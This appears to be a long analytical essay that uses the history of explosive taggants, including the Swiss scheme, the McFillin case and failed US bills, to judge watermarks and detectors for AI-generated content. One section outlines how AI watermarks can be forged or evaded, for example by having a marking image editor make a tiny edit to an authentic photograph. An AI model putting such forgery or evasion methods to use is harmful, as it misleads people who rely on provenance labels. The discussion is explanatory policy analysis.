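A platform that can recognise AI output directly does not need a mark. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) describes how the music streaming service Deezer has been doing this since early 2025. Its software looks for unintended signatures in the output of music generators and can recognise songs from the most widely used, such as Suno and Udio. Between January 2025 and August 2026 it detected more than 42 million AI tracks.

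By October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer found that in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that someone had inflated the number of plays to collect royalties. It labels the tracks, leaves them out of its recommendations, and pays nothing for streams it judges fraudulent.

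The fraudsters resemble the careless bombers the police had in mind. Deezer began labelling AI music in June 2025, yet the number of AI tracks kept rising. Evidently many uploaders either do not know that Deezer can recognise their tracks or do not care, since uploading another costs them almost nothing. This evidence is also biased, because Deezer can count only the tracks its software recognises, and a fraudster with an unusual generator might escape detection. Wendel reports progress in recognising music from generators new to the software.

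Detection errors matter more at this scale. Zhao and colleagues note that detectors of unmarked content typically have error rates of at least about one in a thousand, and that their makers can measure those rates only on limited sets of examples. If Deezer received 90,000 human-made tracks on a peak day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 90 of them would drop out of its recommendations. With errors like these, labelling a track is tolerable if the musician can challenge the label, but accusing the musician of fraud would not be.

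Music suits this approach unusually well. A few generators produce much of the AI music, and every track has to pass through the platform before anyone can hear it. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97 per cent of people could not tell AI songs from human ones, so software was detecting what most listeners could not. The outlook is worse elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues say that detectors face fundamental limits with material unlike their training examples, and the Internet Watch Foundation reports that its analysts can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the real child it depicts. For most text and many images, people still have little other evidence when a mark is missing.

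### How fast skill spreads

The number of people who avoid a mark depends partly on how easily one person can pass the skill to others. Bombmaking skill spread slowly. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Puerto Rican group FALN had committed no bombings in New York since losing its bombmaker there more than a year earlier. Many published instructions were incomplete or wrong, and each new bomber had to do the dangerous work in person.

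Skill did spread within one well-organised group, the IRA. British officials said it improved its tactics and explosives almost as quickly as the authorities improved their controls. The Office of Technology Assessment feared that a taggant programme might eventually encourage American bombers to become more skilled and to cooperate. Bomb-making knowledge can also spread over the internet, as the National Research Council noted in 1998, but someone who reads instructions there still has to carry them out.

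Skill in using AI can spread as software, so the recipient does not have to learn it. On one dark-web forum that the Internet Watch Foundation examined in December 2025, users could choose from 202 models that others had adapted for producing abuse images. Some discussions in which offenders shared models drew tens of thousands of views. Single applications now do what once took several tools and some expertise. The foundation counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, when developers released several open-source video models that offenders immediately adopted.

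View counts do not measure the number of users, and part of the jump in videos reflects better models rather than shared skill. The figures also concern the making of illegal images, so they do not show how fast tools for defeating watermarks spread. But those tools are software too, and there is little reason to expect them to spread more slowly. The split between groups that reassured the police in 1980 is therefore less reassuring for AI. The small minority of bombers who could avoid taggants could not easily do it for anyone else, but a small minority of skilled AI users can write a program that defeats watermarks for everybody.

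Governments can try to slow this by acting against distributors of such software. In February 2025 the British government proposed to make it a crime to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. The EU code's ban on selling tools meant to get round marks binds only its signatories, and the companies most likely to sell such tools have probably not signed.

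Old dynamite eventually becomes unusable, but a downloaded open-weight model does not deteriorate, so copies that don't mark their output can remain in use no matter how strict later rules are.

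## What a recovered mark is worth as evidence

A mark that bombers do not avoid is still of little use unless it helps someone to catch or convict them. Switzerland has the only long record of recovering marks after real bombings. Its officials gave ATF these figures for 1984 to 1994:

| | Bomb attacks | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators recovered taggants | 63 | 28 | 44% |
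| Investigators recovered none | 191 | 31 | 16% |
| All | 254 | 59 | 23% |

If police had been equally likely to solve both kinds of case, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

If taggants caused the whole difference, police would have solved about 16 per cent of the 63 tagged cases without them, or ten. They solved 28, so taggants would account for about 18 extra solved cases in ten years, or fewer than two a year. That is the most generous reading of the figures, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

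### Other explanations for the Swiss gap

Investigators find taggants when a bomber has used a commercial blasting explosive, and in Switzerland such explosives can also be traced in other ways. Buyers need a licence, the cantonal police approve the purchase, and retailers keep sales records for five years. Someone who fills a pipe with sporting gunpowder needs no licence, and the shop may not ask for identification. Even without taggants, police would probably solve a larger share of bombings that used commercial explosives than of those that used gunpowder.

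Police effort also differs from case to case. Officials at the Zurich laboratory told ATF that they do not always try to analyse taggants. A serious attack is more likely than a damaged mailbox to get both a careful search for taggants and a large team of detectives.

The type of crime may matter even more, because the Swiss count safe-breakings as bomb attacks. The National Research Council reported that 23 of 187 incidents with improvised devices and 31 of 71 safe-breakings were solved. Its text says that all 54 solved cases involved tagged explosives, which cannot be right because the Swiss solved only 28 tagged cases. But 54 is also the total printed in the Council's table for all solved cases, tagged or not, although the table's rows add up to 59.

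If 23 and 31 are the totals for each type of crime, Swiss police solved 44 per cent of safe-breakings and 12 per cent of the other attacks. Safe-breakers probably used commercial explosives more often than people who blew up mailboxes, and probably reoffended more often too. Much of the gap between tagged and untagged cases could then come from the difference between professional burglars and vandals. This is a guess about garbled figures, but the comparison proves little without a breakdown by type of crime.

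A fairer test would compare how often the police solved bombings with tagged dynamite and bombings with untagged dynamite. The Council's yearly figures for 1989 to 1994 list 10 with taggants and 21 without, but do not show how many of each the police solved.

Swiss officials later told ATF that they had never relied on statistics to justify the programme and so had not regularly tracked its effectiveness. In 2006 a federal police spokesman said that marking alone could not identify a bomber but was "an important part of the mosaic of police work", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest*. He added, without giving figures, that the odds of success were much lower without it. The National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use* calls the usefulness of the Swiss experience controversial, partly because the Swiss and American explosives industries differ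 so much.

The Swiss police told the National Research Council that taggants help them identify stolen explosives and connect attacks by the same bomber. A single code can cover more than 50 products and as many as 300 distributors and users, so a code from a single bombing gives detectives little information. But if two bombs of similar design contain the same code, detectives have a reason to investigate them together.

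The laboratory estimated in 1996 that taggants had been among the evidence in about 15 prosecutions since 1980. The generous reading requires 18 extra solved cases in only ten years. Both numbers can be right only if taggants often gave police a lead that prosecutors did not need in court.

### What date codes did for American investigators

American evidence comes mostly from unexploded bombs, where the code on the dynamite wrapper served the same purpose as a taggant. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a sample of 55 cases in which ATF had such a code. Investigators forwarded six of them (11 per cent) for prosecution, about twice the rate for cases without a code. That is about three extra cases, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high roughly one time in 12.

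A separate review of ten attempted bombings found the code useful in four, not useful in five and of doubtful use in one. The Institute of Makers of Explosives estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of all traces led to a prosecution. The industry had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because police also trace abandoned and lost explosives. The evidence is consistent with a modest benefit, but the samples are too small to rule out no benefit.

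### The McFillin case

American prosecutors have one well-known conviction that involved taggants. On 10 May 1979, at Sparrows Point in Maryland, a bomb exploded when Nathan Allen turned on either the lights or the ignition of his truck, killing him and injuring his passenger. *United States of America, Appellee, v. James L. Mcfillin, Appellant* (1981), the federal Fourth Circuit appeals court's ruling on the case, sets out the evidence against James McFillin, Allen's relative and neighbour.

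The bomb happened to contain explosive from ATF's pilot, which was then under way. All but one of the chips that ATF analysed had the code for a batch of Tovex 220 that DuPont made in Martinsburg, West Virginia, on 2 December 1978. A dealer in Martinsburg bought some of that batch, and in March 1979 he sold two sticks of Tovex 220 to McFillin.

The police had a good deal of other evidence. McFillin believed that his wife was in love with Allen. Two days before the murder he told a neighbour's son that he would like to blow up Allen's house. In the boot of his car, investigators found wires that matched those at the scene and a notebook in his handwriting that listed Allen's shifts. He lied to ATF's agents several times, and even bought more explosives and handed them over as the sticks he had bought in March. A jury convicted him on 19 December 1979. (The ruling gives the year as 1980, but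 the Office of Technology Assessment had already reported the conviction in April of that year.)

The prosecutors called the taggants a key piece of evidence, but McFillin was already a prime suspect when his name appeared on the list of buyers. The National Research Council wrote in 1998 that the importance of the taggants in convicting him was "still being debated".

Both views can be reasonable, because a list of buyers can be used either to find suspects or to test an existing suspicion. Suppose that 100 people bought explosive from a batch, and that 1 million adults live close enough to have planted the bomb. Detectives with no suspect have 100 people to investigate, most of whom blast rock for a living. But if they already suspect someone for other reasons, the chance that an innocent person would be on the list is only about one in 10,000. That chance is higher if the suspect works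 with explosives, but coincidence is still a poor explanation.

The lists in the pilot were probably short enough for this. ATF found that between 2 and 68 companies and users had handled each batch, from factory to final use. The taggants did not lead police to McFillin, but they tied the explosive in the bomb to a purchase in his own name, which the wires and the notebook could not do. I think that link was valuable, although the jury might well have convicted him without it.

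### Whether courts accept taggants

McFillin argued on appeal that the jury should never have heard about the taggants. The Fourth Circuit rejected each of his grounds.

The defendant argued that putting taggants in explosives was an unreasonable search, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The court answered that he had no expectation of privacy in a parking lot and had given up any claim to the explosive by leaving it there. He also argued that secret marking would allow government surveillance of innocent activities. The court replied that the taggants revealed "nothing intimate", only a purchase from a licensed dealer.

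McFillin's other argument was that the taggant evidence was unreliable. Under a 1923 precedent called *Frye*, a court should admit evidence from a new scientific theory only if the relevant field generally accepts it, and he said that the explosives industry did not accept taggants. The court saw no new theory to assess, because people already knew that small solid particles can be mixed into a thick substance, recovered and read, and that statistics can allow for a few stray particles.

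The court was probably right about the science, but the evidence it heard on reliability was one-sided. Both experts who testified worked for ATF, which had sponsored the taggants, and the ruling mentions no independent expert. One of the two, Gerald Fuller, who managed the programme, said that taggants had survived more than 300 test explosions, with one exception that he blamed on an improperly conducted test.

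No defendant in Switzerland had challenged taggant evidence by 1996. This is weak support for its reliability, because taggants were only one item of evidence among several and defence lawyers may have found the other items easier to challenge.

A court assessing an AI watermark would face a similar problem, because the people who know most about the watermark work for the company that made it. The court's answer on privacy in McFillin's case might also be harder to apply to AI marks. McFillin had bought a regulated product from a dealer, whereas an AI mark could be in a private letter or political cartoon that a person wrote or published.

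### Stray taggants

A little of each batch stays in the factory's machinery and gets into the next one, so a sample from a single batch contains a few chips with the previous batch's code. The odd chip in McFillin's case presumably came from this carryover. The Swiss accept up to one old chip for every ten new ones. If the laboratory finds more, the federal police write to the manufacturer, and the laboratory identifies the cause in 60 to 80 per cent of cases.

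This helps to explain why the laboratory wants at least ten chips from a crater. Suppose that one chip in 11 is a stray, the most the Swiss allow. The chance that most of the recovered chips are strays is then about 2 per cent if investigators find three, and below one in 10,000 if they find ten.

That calculation covers only chips that stray from the factory. Chips from mining can also end up in building materials, and the National Academies' *Probabilistic Aspects of Taggant Recovery* describes how a large bomb might pulverise a wall and scatter the chips already in it over the debris. Under a mandate, recovered chips would therefore become weaker evidence as more tagged material ended up in buildings and soil.

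Swiss experience does not show how serious this would be in a country with a large mining industry. ATF also expected codes to mix beyond an acceptable level in American factories, which run continuously instead of in batches.

Text can pick up a stray mark more simply, through quotation. If a reporter quotes three paragraphs from a chatbot, a detector may correctly find a watermark in an article otherwise written by a person. Someone has to read the article to see why the mark is there.

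### When investigators find no taggants

In May 1998 ATF took part in tests in Israel that showed how few chips investigators may find after a very large bomb explodes. The testers blew up two vehicles, each carrying a ton of ANFO. One charge contained two pounds of fluorescent glass beads, and the testers recovered none. The other contained a pound of Microtrace's plastic chips, at least 3 million of them. The testers sifted about 50 pounds of debris and found nine chips they could identify.

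High winds had delayed both searches until the next day, and ATF wanted more tests before drawing conclusions. But nine chips is one fewer than the Zurich laboratory requires, so under its rule investigators would have concluded that the bomb contained no taggants.

Some of the 191 "untagged" Swiss cases may therefore have involved tagged explosives. The 21 dynamite bombings between 1989 and 1994 in which no taggants were found are suspicious because they happened at least nine years after marking became compulsory, and dynamite normally lasts only a few years. The bombers must have used foreign or very old dynamite, or the laboratory missed the taggants.

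The National Research Council pointed out that the Swiss figures cannot show how often the laboratory misses chips, because the laboratory counts every miss as an untagged explosive.

### What other clues already show

A taggant is worth only what it adds to the rest of the evidence, as the National Research Council pointed out in its study of gunpowder. A pipe bomb leaves pieces of pipe, tape, wire and battery, and often unburnt grains of powder. The FBI and ATF laboratories could usually identify the type of smokeless powder by measuring the grains, analysing their chemistry and comparing the results with a database.

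Ordinary objects can be as distinctive as a coded chip. The bomb at Centennial Park in Atlanta during the 1996 Olympics contained about six pounds of masonry nails. Both the type and quantity were unusual, so the FBI asked anyone who knew of such a purchase to come forward.

Taggants would have helped most with powders that were missing from the databases. Both laboratories' databases had gaps because staff were busy with casework, and when a powder was missing, staff lost time visiting manufacturers or never identified it. Hiring people to complete the databases might have given police much of the same benefit without marking gunpowder, although it would not have shown who bought it.

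### What a flag on an AI image means

Marks on AI output don't yet have a record like the Swiss one for explosives, since the EU's marking requirement is only four months old. Simple arithmetic can still show how far to trust them.

Suppose that a platform receives a million images, and that AI made 100,000 of them. The AI systems mark 60 per cent of their images, and 90 per cent of those marks survive until the platform checks them. The detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the images that AI did not make. The results are:

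| | AI-made | Not AI-made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54,000 | 900 | 54,900 |
| Not flagged | 46,000 | 899,100 | 945,100 |

About 98 per cent of flagged images are AI-made (54,000 out of 54,900). The absence of a flag lowers the chance that an image is AI-made only from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent (46,000 out of 945,100 unflagged images).

The reliability of a flag depends heavily on how common AI images are among those tested. Suppose a newspaper runs the same detector on a million photographs in its archive, of which AI made only 1,000. The detector flags 540 of those and 999 genuine photographs, so about two flags in three are wrong.

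The value of a recovered mark as evidence also depends on the detector's error rate. Published tests of text watermarks have often used detectors that flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, ten times the rate in this example. If the platform's detector had that error rate, it would flag 9,000 genuine images, and about one flag in seven would be wrong.

The average also doesn't show how well the detector finds the images that matter most. Suppose 2,000 of the AI images are meant to deceive, and their makers avoid or remove the mark nine times out of ten. The detector finds 200 and misses 1,800. More than 99 per cent of its flags are on harmless AI images or are false positives. The flags still identify AI images accurately, but the platform would be wrong to treat flagged images as suspected deceptions or unflagged images as safe.

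### False positives and who gets them

Susser and colleagues explain that the makers of a watermark can often guarantee how rarely its pattern would appear in human work by chance. Software that looks for a typical AI style comes with no such guarantee, because some people naturally write like AI.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions. Susser and colleagues warn that developers may test their detectors on an unrepresentative sample of human writing, and that the errors could then fall mainly on certain groups, such as people learning English. As a reason to check, they cite earlier research showing that speech recognition worked worse for some groups than for others. Their concern about watermarks is not a measured result, and only testing can show whether it is justified.

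### Forged marks

A forged mark could make genuine work look AI-made. In 1980, the Office of Technology Assessment noted that someone could similarly set off explosives detectors on purpose by putting a detection taggant on something harmless. They might do this to cause false alarms until guards stopped trusting the detectors.

Most current AI watermarks use the same secret key for marking and detection. Susser and colleagues point out that anyone who has the detector, with the key inside, can also make marked content. A provider can keep the key on its own servers and only let people submit items for checking, but someone who submits enough items may still learn how to get round the mark. Researchers are working on detectors that cannot be used for forgery, but Susser and colleagues doubt that marks designed for such detectors will be very robust.

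A forger may not need the watermarking key. If an image generator marks everything it edits, the forger can upload an authentic photograph of a politician, ask for a change too small to notice, and get back nearly the same photograph with a genuine watermark. The forger can then publish it as proof that the original was fake. The mark correctly shows that the system processed the picture, but most viewers would wrongly take this as evidence of fabrication.

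Signed metadata is much harder to forge than a watermark, because whoever checks a signature does not need the private key. A valid signature is therefore better evidence of origin. A missing signature is even less informative than a missing watermark, because metadata is easy to strip. Signatures and watermarks can also conflict, as Susser and colleagues note. In the example of the politician, the original might have a camera's signature and the edited copy an AI watermark. Only someone with both files can work out what happened.

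### How people read the marks

Courts at least have a way of dealing with uncertain evidence. Susser and colleagues imagine a trial in which lawyers explain a watermark, experts dispute it and a judge oversees the argument, though they admit that courts also misread forensic evidence. Most people who check AI marks will have no such help. Susser and colleagues give the example of a professor who learns that there is a 68 per cent likelihood that an essay contains AI text, and who decides with too much confidence that the student cheated. If that figure were accurate, about one in three such accusations would be wrong.

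McFillin had a hearing on the reliability of taggants before the jury heard about them. A student accused of cheating will rarely get a similar hearing. A university should therefore probably use a watermark much as detectives used the taggants, to support or weaken a suspicion that rests on something else, such as missing drafts. The watermark is also unlikely to show whose account produced the text, since Susser and colleagues think that most text, unlike an image or video, cannot hold enough information for that.

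Susser and colleagues warn that if a platform sets its threshold for labelling content as AI-made too high, casual readers may assume that everything unlabelled is real. In the invented example above, that assumption would be wrong for 46,000 images, including 1,800 of the 2,000 made to deceive. A platform could reduce the problem by telling users roughly what share of unlabelled images it expects to be AI-made. Susser and colleagues suggest publishing a similar figure for the platform as a whole, but they do not know whether it would make people more careful, more trusting or more suspicious of the platform.

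A correct label can also give a false impression. When Meta began labelling AI images that users shared on Facebook and Instagram, its detector also flagged authentic photographs that people had only retouched with AI tools. Users complained that the label made their pictures look entirely AI-generated, and Meta changed its policy.

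## Why some marking rules were adopted and others dropped

The Swiss have recovered more taggants after real bombings than anyone else, but they still cannot show how much the taggants help. They have nevertheless required them in explosives since 1980, while the United States tested the same taggant and never required it. The strength of the evidence explains little of this difference. The politics of each decision explain more, as they do for a marking rule that the United States did adopt.

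### Package codes and gunpowder

In March 1970, during a wave of political bombings, the Nixon administration proposed federal controls on explosives. The Trace (2018), a news site that covers gun violence, describes what followed, drawing on a report by the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group. In July the NRA's president, Woodson Scott, told a House subcommittee that regulating gunpowder would "place unnecessary burdens" on gun owners. Congress passed the controls, which led to the date and shift codes on dynamite cartridges, but exempted most smokeless powder, and black powder in amounts up to five pounds.

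Congress later raised the limit for black powder to 50 pounds if the buyer wanted it for sporting, cultural or recreational use. According to a White House file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the NRA and several antique-gun clubs supported the change, while the Justice and Treasury departments opposed it.

By the time Congress considered a taggant bill, it had twice given gunpowder special treatment at the request of its users. Requiring taggants in gunpowder would have reversed that.

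### The American bill of 1979

Taggants had broad support at first. ATF had worked on the idea with the explosives industry since 1973, when it formed an advisory committee that included industry representatives. In 1978 the Treasury told senators that every type of explosive could be tagged by 1981, according to a Senate Intelligence Committee report.

Senator Ribicoff introduced the taggant bill, *S. 333*, in the U.S. Senate on 5 February 1979, with 15 co-sponsors from both parties, including the Republicans Howard Baker and Bob Dole. Taggants were one part of a long antiterrorism bill that also covered sanctions on countries that helped terrorists and security at foreign airports. Ribicoff told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that four Senate committees had cleared a similar bill the year before, but that some House committees had not finished in time. At the same hearings,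 the airlines' trade association strongly supported taggants and asked for more work on taggants used for detection.

The opponents were fewer, but they cared more about this one provision. They objected on safety and cost, and Knox told the committee that the programme seemed designed more to expand ATF's "authority, manpower, and budget" than to fight crime. The four manufacturers in the pilot eventually withdrew, citing the compatibility tests and the explosion at Goex's factory.

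The work was also falling behind schedule. In April 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment expected work on the identification taggant to last until 1983. It thought factories could not add taggants to all commercial explosives before late 1984, and that detection taggants would take until at least 1985. ATF called these dates too pessimistic, but the Treasury's date of 1981 now looked unrealistic.

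The Office gave Congress three options:

- Pass a law that required taggants, with a procedure for deciding when they were ready. The Office warned that the Treasury might be the wrong department to decide, because its own bureau had developed them.
- Put off the law, but encourage ATF to finish its work so that Congress could consider one later.
- Pass no law, and encourage the government to look for other ways to catch bombers.

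Congress passed no law, and it ruled out the second option by cutting off ATF's research. ATF later wrote that a House appropriations subcommittee voted in October 1980 to stop the bureau from spending more on taggants. From then until 1993, ATF's annual funding laws intermittently banned tagging "research, development, or implementation".

The sources disagree about when the funding stopped. The Trace, citing the New York Times, dates the halt to 1979, and ATF says it spent nothing on taggants after that year. But in April 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment described testing under an ATF contract as ongoing. The contractor may have been using money that ATF had already committed.

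It is also hard to tell how much of this was the NRA's doing. The Trace attributes most of it to the NRA. A 1995 Washington Post article in The Spokesman-Review names both the NRA and the explosives manufacturers, and the 1979 testimony shows both lobbied against the bill. The scope of the ban suggests the NRA was not the only influence. Knox had limited his testimony to identification taggants and dismissed detection taggants as "a laboratory curiosity", yet the ban covered both. It therefore stopped ATF's work on detection taggants, the kind the airlines wanted most, eight years before the Lockerbie bombing.

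### Switzerland

The Swiss parliament passed its explosives law in March 1977, the year the American pilot began, and it took effect in July 1980. Swiss officials gave ATF three reasons for the law. Terrorism had worried the country during the 1970s, the federal government wanted to monitor the production and import of explosives, and other European countries complained that Swiss explosives were too easy to get.

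Taggants were a small part of the Swiss government's requirements for the explosives trade. According to the National Research Council, a requirement to keep explosives in locked stores cut the number of retailers from almost 300 to fewer than 50. Buyers had to take a course and pass an examination, and the expense discouraged most farmers from using explosives. By comparison, manufacturers told ATF that taggants had added 4 to 7 cents per pound to the price of explosives and had not required new staff or machinery. Companies that had accepted the rest of the law had little reason to oppose taggants.

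Officials at the Zurich laboratory said that the law had passed with very little opposition and nobody had publicly challenged it since. They run the scheme, so they are not neutral, but several facts make their account believable. Only three companies made high explosives, and there was no mining industry to complain about the price. The law did not require taggants in smokeless powder or in black powder for sport, so gun owners had no reason to object. Manufacturers also had less to fear from lawsuits than American manufacturers did, because Swiss law made them liable only when people used their products as intended.

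The law's wording also helped. It required only that taggants survive the detonation and be traceable to the manufacturer, so companies could choose among different taggants. By 1996 they were using three.

ATF concluded that the scheme was reasonably effective in Switzerland but could not easily work in the United States, where factories made several hundred times as much explosive. This is a fair technical objection, but it does not explain why Congress was reluctant in 1980, before anyone had Swiss results to compare.

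### The treaty on plastic explosives

A bomb containing plastic explosive destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, and another bomb destroyed a French airliner, UTA flight 772, in September 1989. ATF describes the Montreal Convention as the response to both attacks. About 40 states signed it in March 1991, a little over two years after Lockerbie.

Agreement on marking plastic explosives was easier for several reasons. A few pounds can bring down an airliner, so it was clear why they mattered more than other explosives. According to the National Research Council, governments gave priority to screening passengers and baggage after Lockerbie. The treaty required a marker that airports could detect with machines they could already buy.

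The marker also solved a problem that no country could solve alone, because a bomber could buy plastic explosive in one country, put it on an aircraft in a second and destroy the aircraft over a third. Each government therefore benefited when other countries marked their explosives, and a treaty was the obvious way to arrange this. Taggants in Swiss dynamite mainly help the Swiss police, so other governments had less reason to ask for them.

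Few private buyers had a reason to object to marking plastic explosives. In the United States, the main plastic explosive was the military's C-4, and the Army itself tested and chose the marker. The US government signed the treaty and, as a customer, paid most of the cost. Synthesia, the Czech maker of Semtex, began using a marker in 1991, years before the treaty took effect.

In April 1996 Congress passed the law that carried out the treaty. From April 1997 it was illegal to make, import or export unmarked plastic explosives in the United States, and private owners had until April 1999 to get rid of their stocks. The act dealt with identification taggants much more cautiously.

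### The second American attempt

The Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 killed 168 people and led Congress to consider taggants again. The Clinton administration proposed requiring them, and Senator Dianne Feinstein supported the proposal. Gray reported in *Bomb Bill Rider Exempts Black Powder* that Feinstein agreed to leave black and smokeless powder out of the amendment to win Republican votes. The Senate then approved it 90 to 0.

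The Senate's version would have made the Treasury study taggants for 18 months and then, within six months, issue rules requiring them. Congress would have decided on ammonium nitrate fertiliser, the main ingredient of the Oklahoma City bomb, only after a further study.

The NRA briefly seemed ready to drop its opposition to taggants. A spokesman told the Washington Post that this opposition had nothing to do with high explosives, saying, "We're not the explosives lobby." He added that the NRA would not object to taggants in ammunition either if tests settled the safety questions.

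The act that President Clinton signed in April 1996 was much weaker than the Senate's amendment. Its text appears in the National Research Council's *Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive Materials* (1997). The Treasury had 12 months to study taggants, and afterwards it "may" propose a rule, but only if the study showed that taggants:

- would not endanger life or safety;
- would substantially help the police;
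- would not substantially impair the explosive;
- would not have a substantially adverse effect on the environment; and
- would not cost more than they were worth.

A rule would then have taken effect after 270 days unless Congress changed or rejected it. That default seems to favor supporters of taggants, but the five conditions put the burden of proof on them. If the study left even one question unsettled, the Treasury had no power to act.

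The act also excluded gunpowder from the study. According to ATF, black and smokeless powders were in 3,175 bombs from 1991 to 1995, or 22 per cent of all bombings and attempts. Dynamite and water gels, the main targets of the taggant programme, were in 140, or 1 per cent. The gap in deaths was smaller. Between 1979 and 1995, bombs filled with gunpowder killed 140 people, and those filled with dynamite or water gels killed 95.

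Dynamite had become a much smaller part of the problem since the first debate. Excluding firebombs and bombs with unidentified fillers, less than 2 per cent of bombs in 1991–95 contained dynamite or water gels, compared with about 31 per cent that contained cap-sensitive explosives in 1978. The categories do not match exactly, but that difference is far too small to explain the fall. Thefts of high explosives and blasting agents also fell, from about 636,000 pounds in 1976–80 to 58,000 pounds in 1991–95, which ATF attributed mainly to better storage.

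### The fight over a gunpowder study

Supporters of taggants could accept that Congress would not yet require them in gunpowder, but they objected to its refusal to study them. In August 1996, an article in the Congressional Record complained that the "far right of the Republican Party" had refused to allow such a study. Feinstein had said much the same in the Senate in April, according to the Congressional Record. The NRA opposed her proposal even though it would have put taggants only in larger purchases of black powder, and not in the small amounts that people buy for antique guns.

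The chip's reaction with Herco powder raised a safety question, but that was a reason to do more research rather than to block research. Some of the NRA's critics overstated their case. One told Salon (1996) that no research supported the NRA's claim that markers would be unsafe, and that the 1980 study had found only a possible loss of performance in one brand of powder.

In late July a pipe bomb filled with gunpowder exploded at the Atlanta Olympics, and in September Congress ordered and funded a separate study of powders. The Los Angeles Times' *The Gun Lobby Takes a Traceable Hit* (1996) says that Congress approved the study over staunch objections from the NRA, but NRA-ILA says that the NRA had backed the proposal and fought hard for its wording. *We Take Another Hit Part I*, from the rival group Gun Owners of America, lists the study among the bill's faults.

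Both accounts may be partly true. The NRA had opposed a study in the spring, when ATF would probably have run it. The September law assigned the study to an independent panel from the National Academy of Sciences and required it to examine questions the NRA cared about. These included whether taggants would harm the quality of a broad sample of powders, whether they would reduce demand for ammunition, and whether terrorists could evade them by making their own powder. The NRA probably accepted a study it could no longer stop and worked to get terms it liked.

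### "Not at the present time"

The National Research Council finished both studies in 1998. It advised against requiring taggants in explosives "at the present time". Its committee on powders used the same phrase in advising against detection markers and identification taggants, and found no technically feasible system for gunpowder. According to NRA-ILA's summary, the committee also reported that bombs containing these powders killed about ten people a year and injured about 100.

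ATF's enthusiasm for taggants had faded by then. In 1979 the bureau had been their main advocate, including for their use in gunpowder. At a meeting of the powder committee in January 1998, its representative said that ATF had no official position on them, according to the National Research Council. ATF may have been reticent because it was paying for the study, but the idea had still lost its most important sponsor.

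ATF's own study of other explosives moved slowly. Its 1997 progress report made no recommendations and listed 15 remaining tasks. The Oklahoma City case was one cause of delay. While the trial was pending, a court-approved agreement barred ATF from testing improvised bombs that used more than 50 pounds of ammonium nitrate. This delayed ATF's tests of large ammonium nitrate bombs by about two years, including tests of whether taggants would survive in them.

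In its 1998 report, ATF recommended that the government stop treating the Swiss scheme as a model for immediate use. It agreed with the National Research Council that a decision on identification taggants would be premature, and noted that criminals made the great majority of bombs from other materials. It promised more reports and tests, but no mandate followed.

Congress's 1980 decision did much to produce this result. It stopped the bureau from answering the main questions about taggants, and Congress later made those answers a condition of any rule. The lack of evidence was then enough to block a rule, and opponents did not have to win the argument again.

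### California's coded handguns

California has tried a different approach to an unproven marking method, microstamping, in which parts inside a pistol stamp a tiny code on the cartridge case as the gun fires. Police who find the case at a shooting could use the code to look up the pistol. As with a taggant, the code would lead to a purchase record, and not necessarily to the person who committed the crime.

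The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 452* (2023) in September 2023. According to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*, the department must first investigate whether microstamping technology works. If it does, the department writes performance standards, licenses companies to make the parts, and checks whether people can buy them. The microstamping requirement can apply to pistols that dealers sell from January 2028 only after these steps are complete.

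The department found microstamping viable in 2025, according to the campaign site Smoking Gun, but claimed only that it "could provide one additional investigatory and evidentiary tool". The Swiss make a similar claim about taggants.

The California law and the federal act of 1996 both make a rule depend on evidence, but California also told a department to create a supply of the required technology by setting standards for manufacturers and offering them licences. The 1996 act told the Treasury to study taggants but gave companies little reason to produce better ones, because they could not know whether anyone would have to buy them. However, California's Department of Justice both builds the system and judges whether it is ready, a conflict of interest that the Office of Technology Assessment also saw in letting the Treasury decide on taggants. It is still uncertain whether the California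 rule will take effect in 2028.

### Comparing the decisions

The table compares these cases with the European and Chinese rules on AI. "Readers" means the people or machines that could read the mark when lawmakers decided.

| Rule and result | Trigger | Breadth | Cost | Makers | Readers in place | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US package codes, 1970: adopted | Political bombings | Packaged explosives; most gunpowder exempt | Very low | A few large firms and many small ones | Yes, anyone who finds the package | NRA, over gunpowder |
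| US bill S. 333, 1979–80: dropped | Terrorism and unsolved bombings | "Any explosive material" | $45 million to $268 million a year | 13 firms made over three-quarters | Laboratories for identification; no finished machine for detection | Explosives makers, NRA |
| Swiss taggants, 1977–80: adopted | Terrorism; neighbours' complaints | Blasting explosives; sporting powder exempt | 4 to 7 cents a pound | 3 | One federal laboratory | Very little |
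| Plastic explosives treaty, 1991: adopted | Lockerbie and UTA bombings | One class of explosive | 2 to 4 per cent of the price of C-4 | Few in each country | Yes, commercial vapour detectors | Little; US makers endorsed it |
| US identification taggants, 1995–98: studied, then dropped | Oklahoma City | Explosives except gunpowder; fertiliser to be studied | At most $41 million a year for cap-sensitive explosives | A few large firms and many small ones | Laboratories, but no routine system | Explosives makers; NRA over gunpowder |
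| California microstamping, 2023: conditional | No single event | Pistols sold by dealers | Not settled | Many | Police already collect cartridge cases | All of the bill's sponsors were Democrats |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: adopted | No single event | AI images, audio, video and most text | Low for each item; heavier for small firms | Many | Partly; providers must supply detectors | Some think tanks and start-up groups |
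| China's AI labelling rules, 2025: adopted | No single event | Several kinds of AI content | Low for metadata | Many | Yes for visible labels and metadata | Hard to judge from outside |

Eight cases are too few to prove any explanation, especially since the table compares them on six points. The cases also influenced one another. The Swiss adopted a chip that Americans had developed, and Congress passed the treaty's requirements in the same act that ordered the taggant study. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a simple explanation is incomplete.

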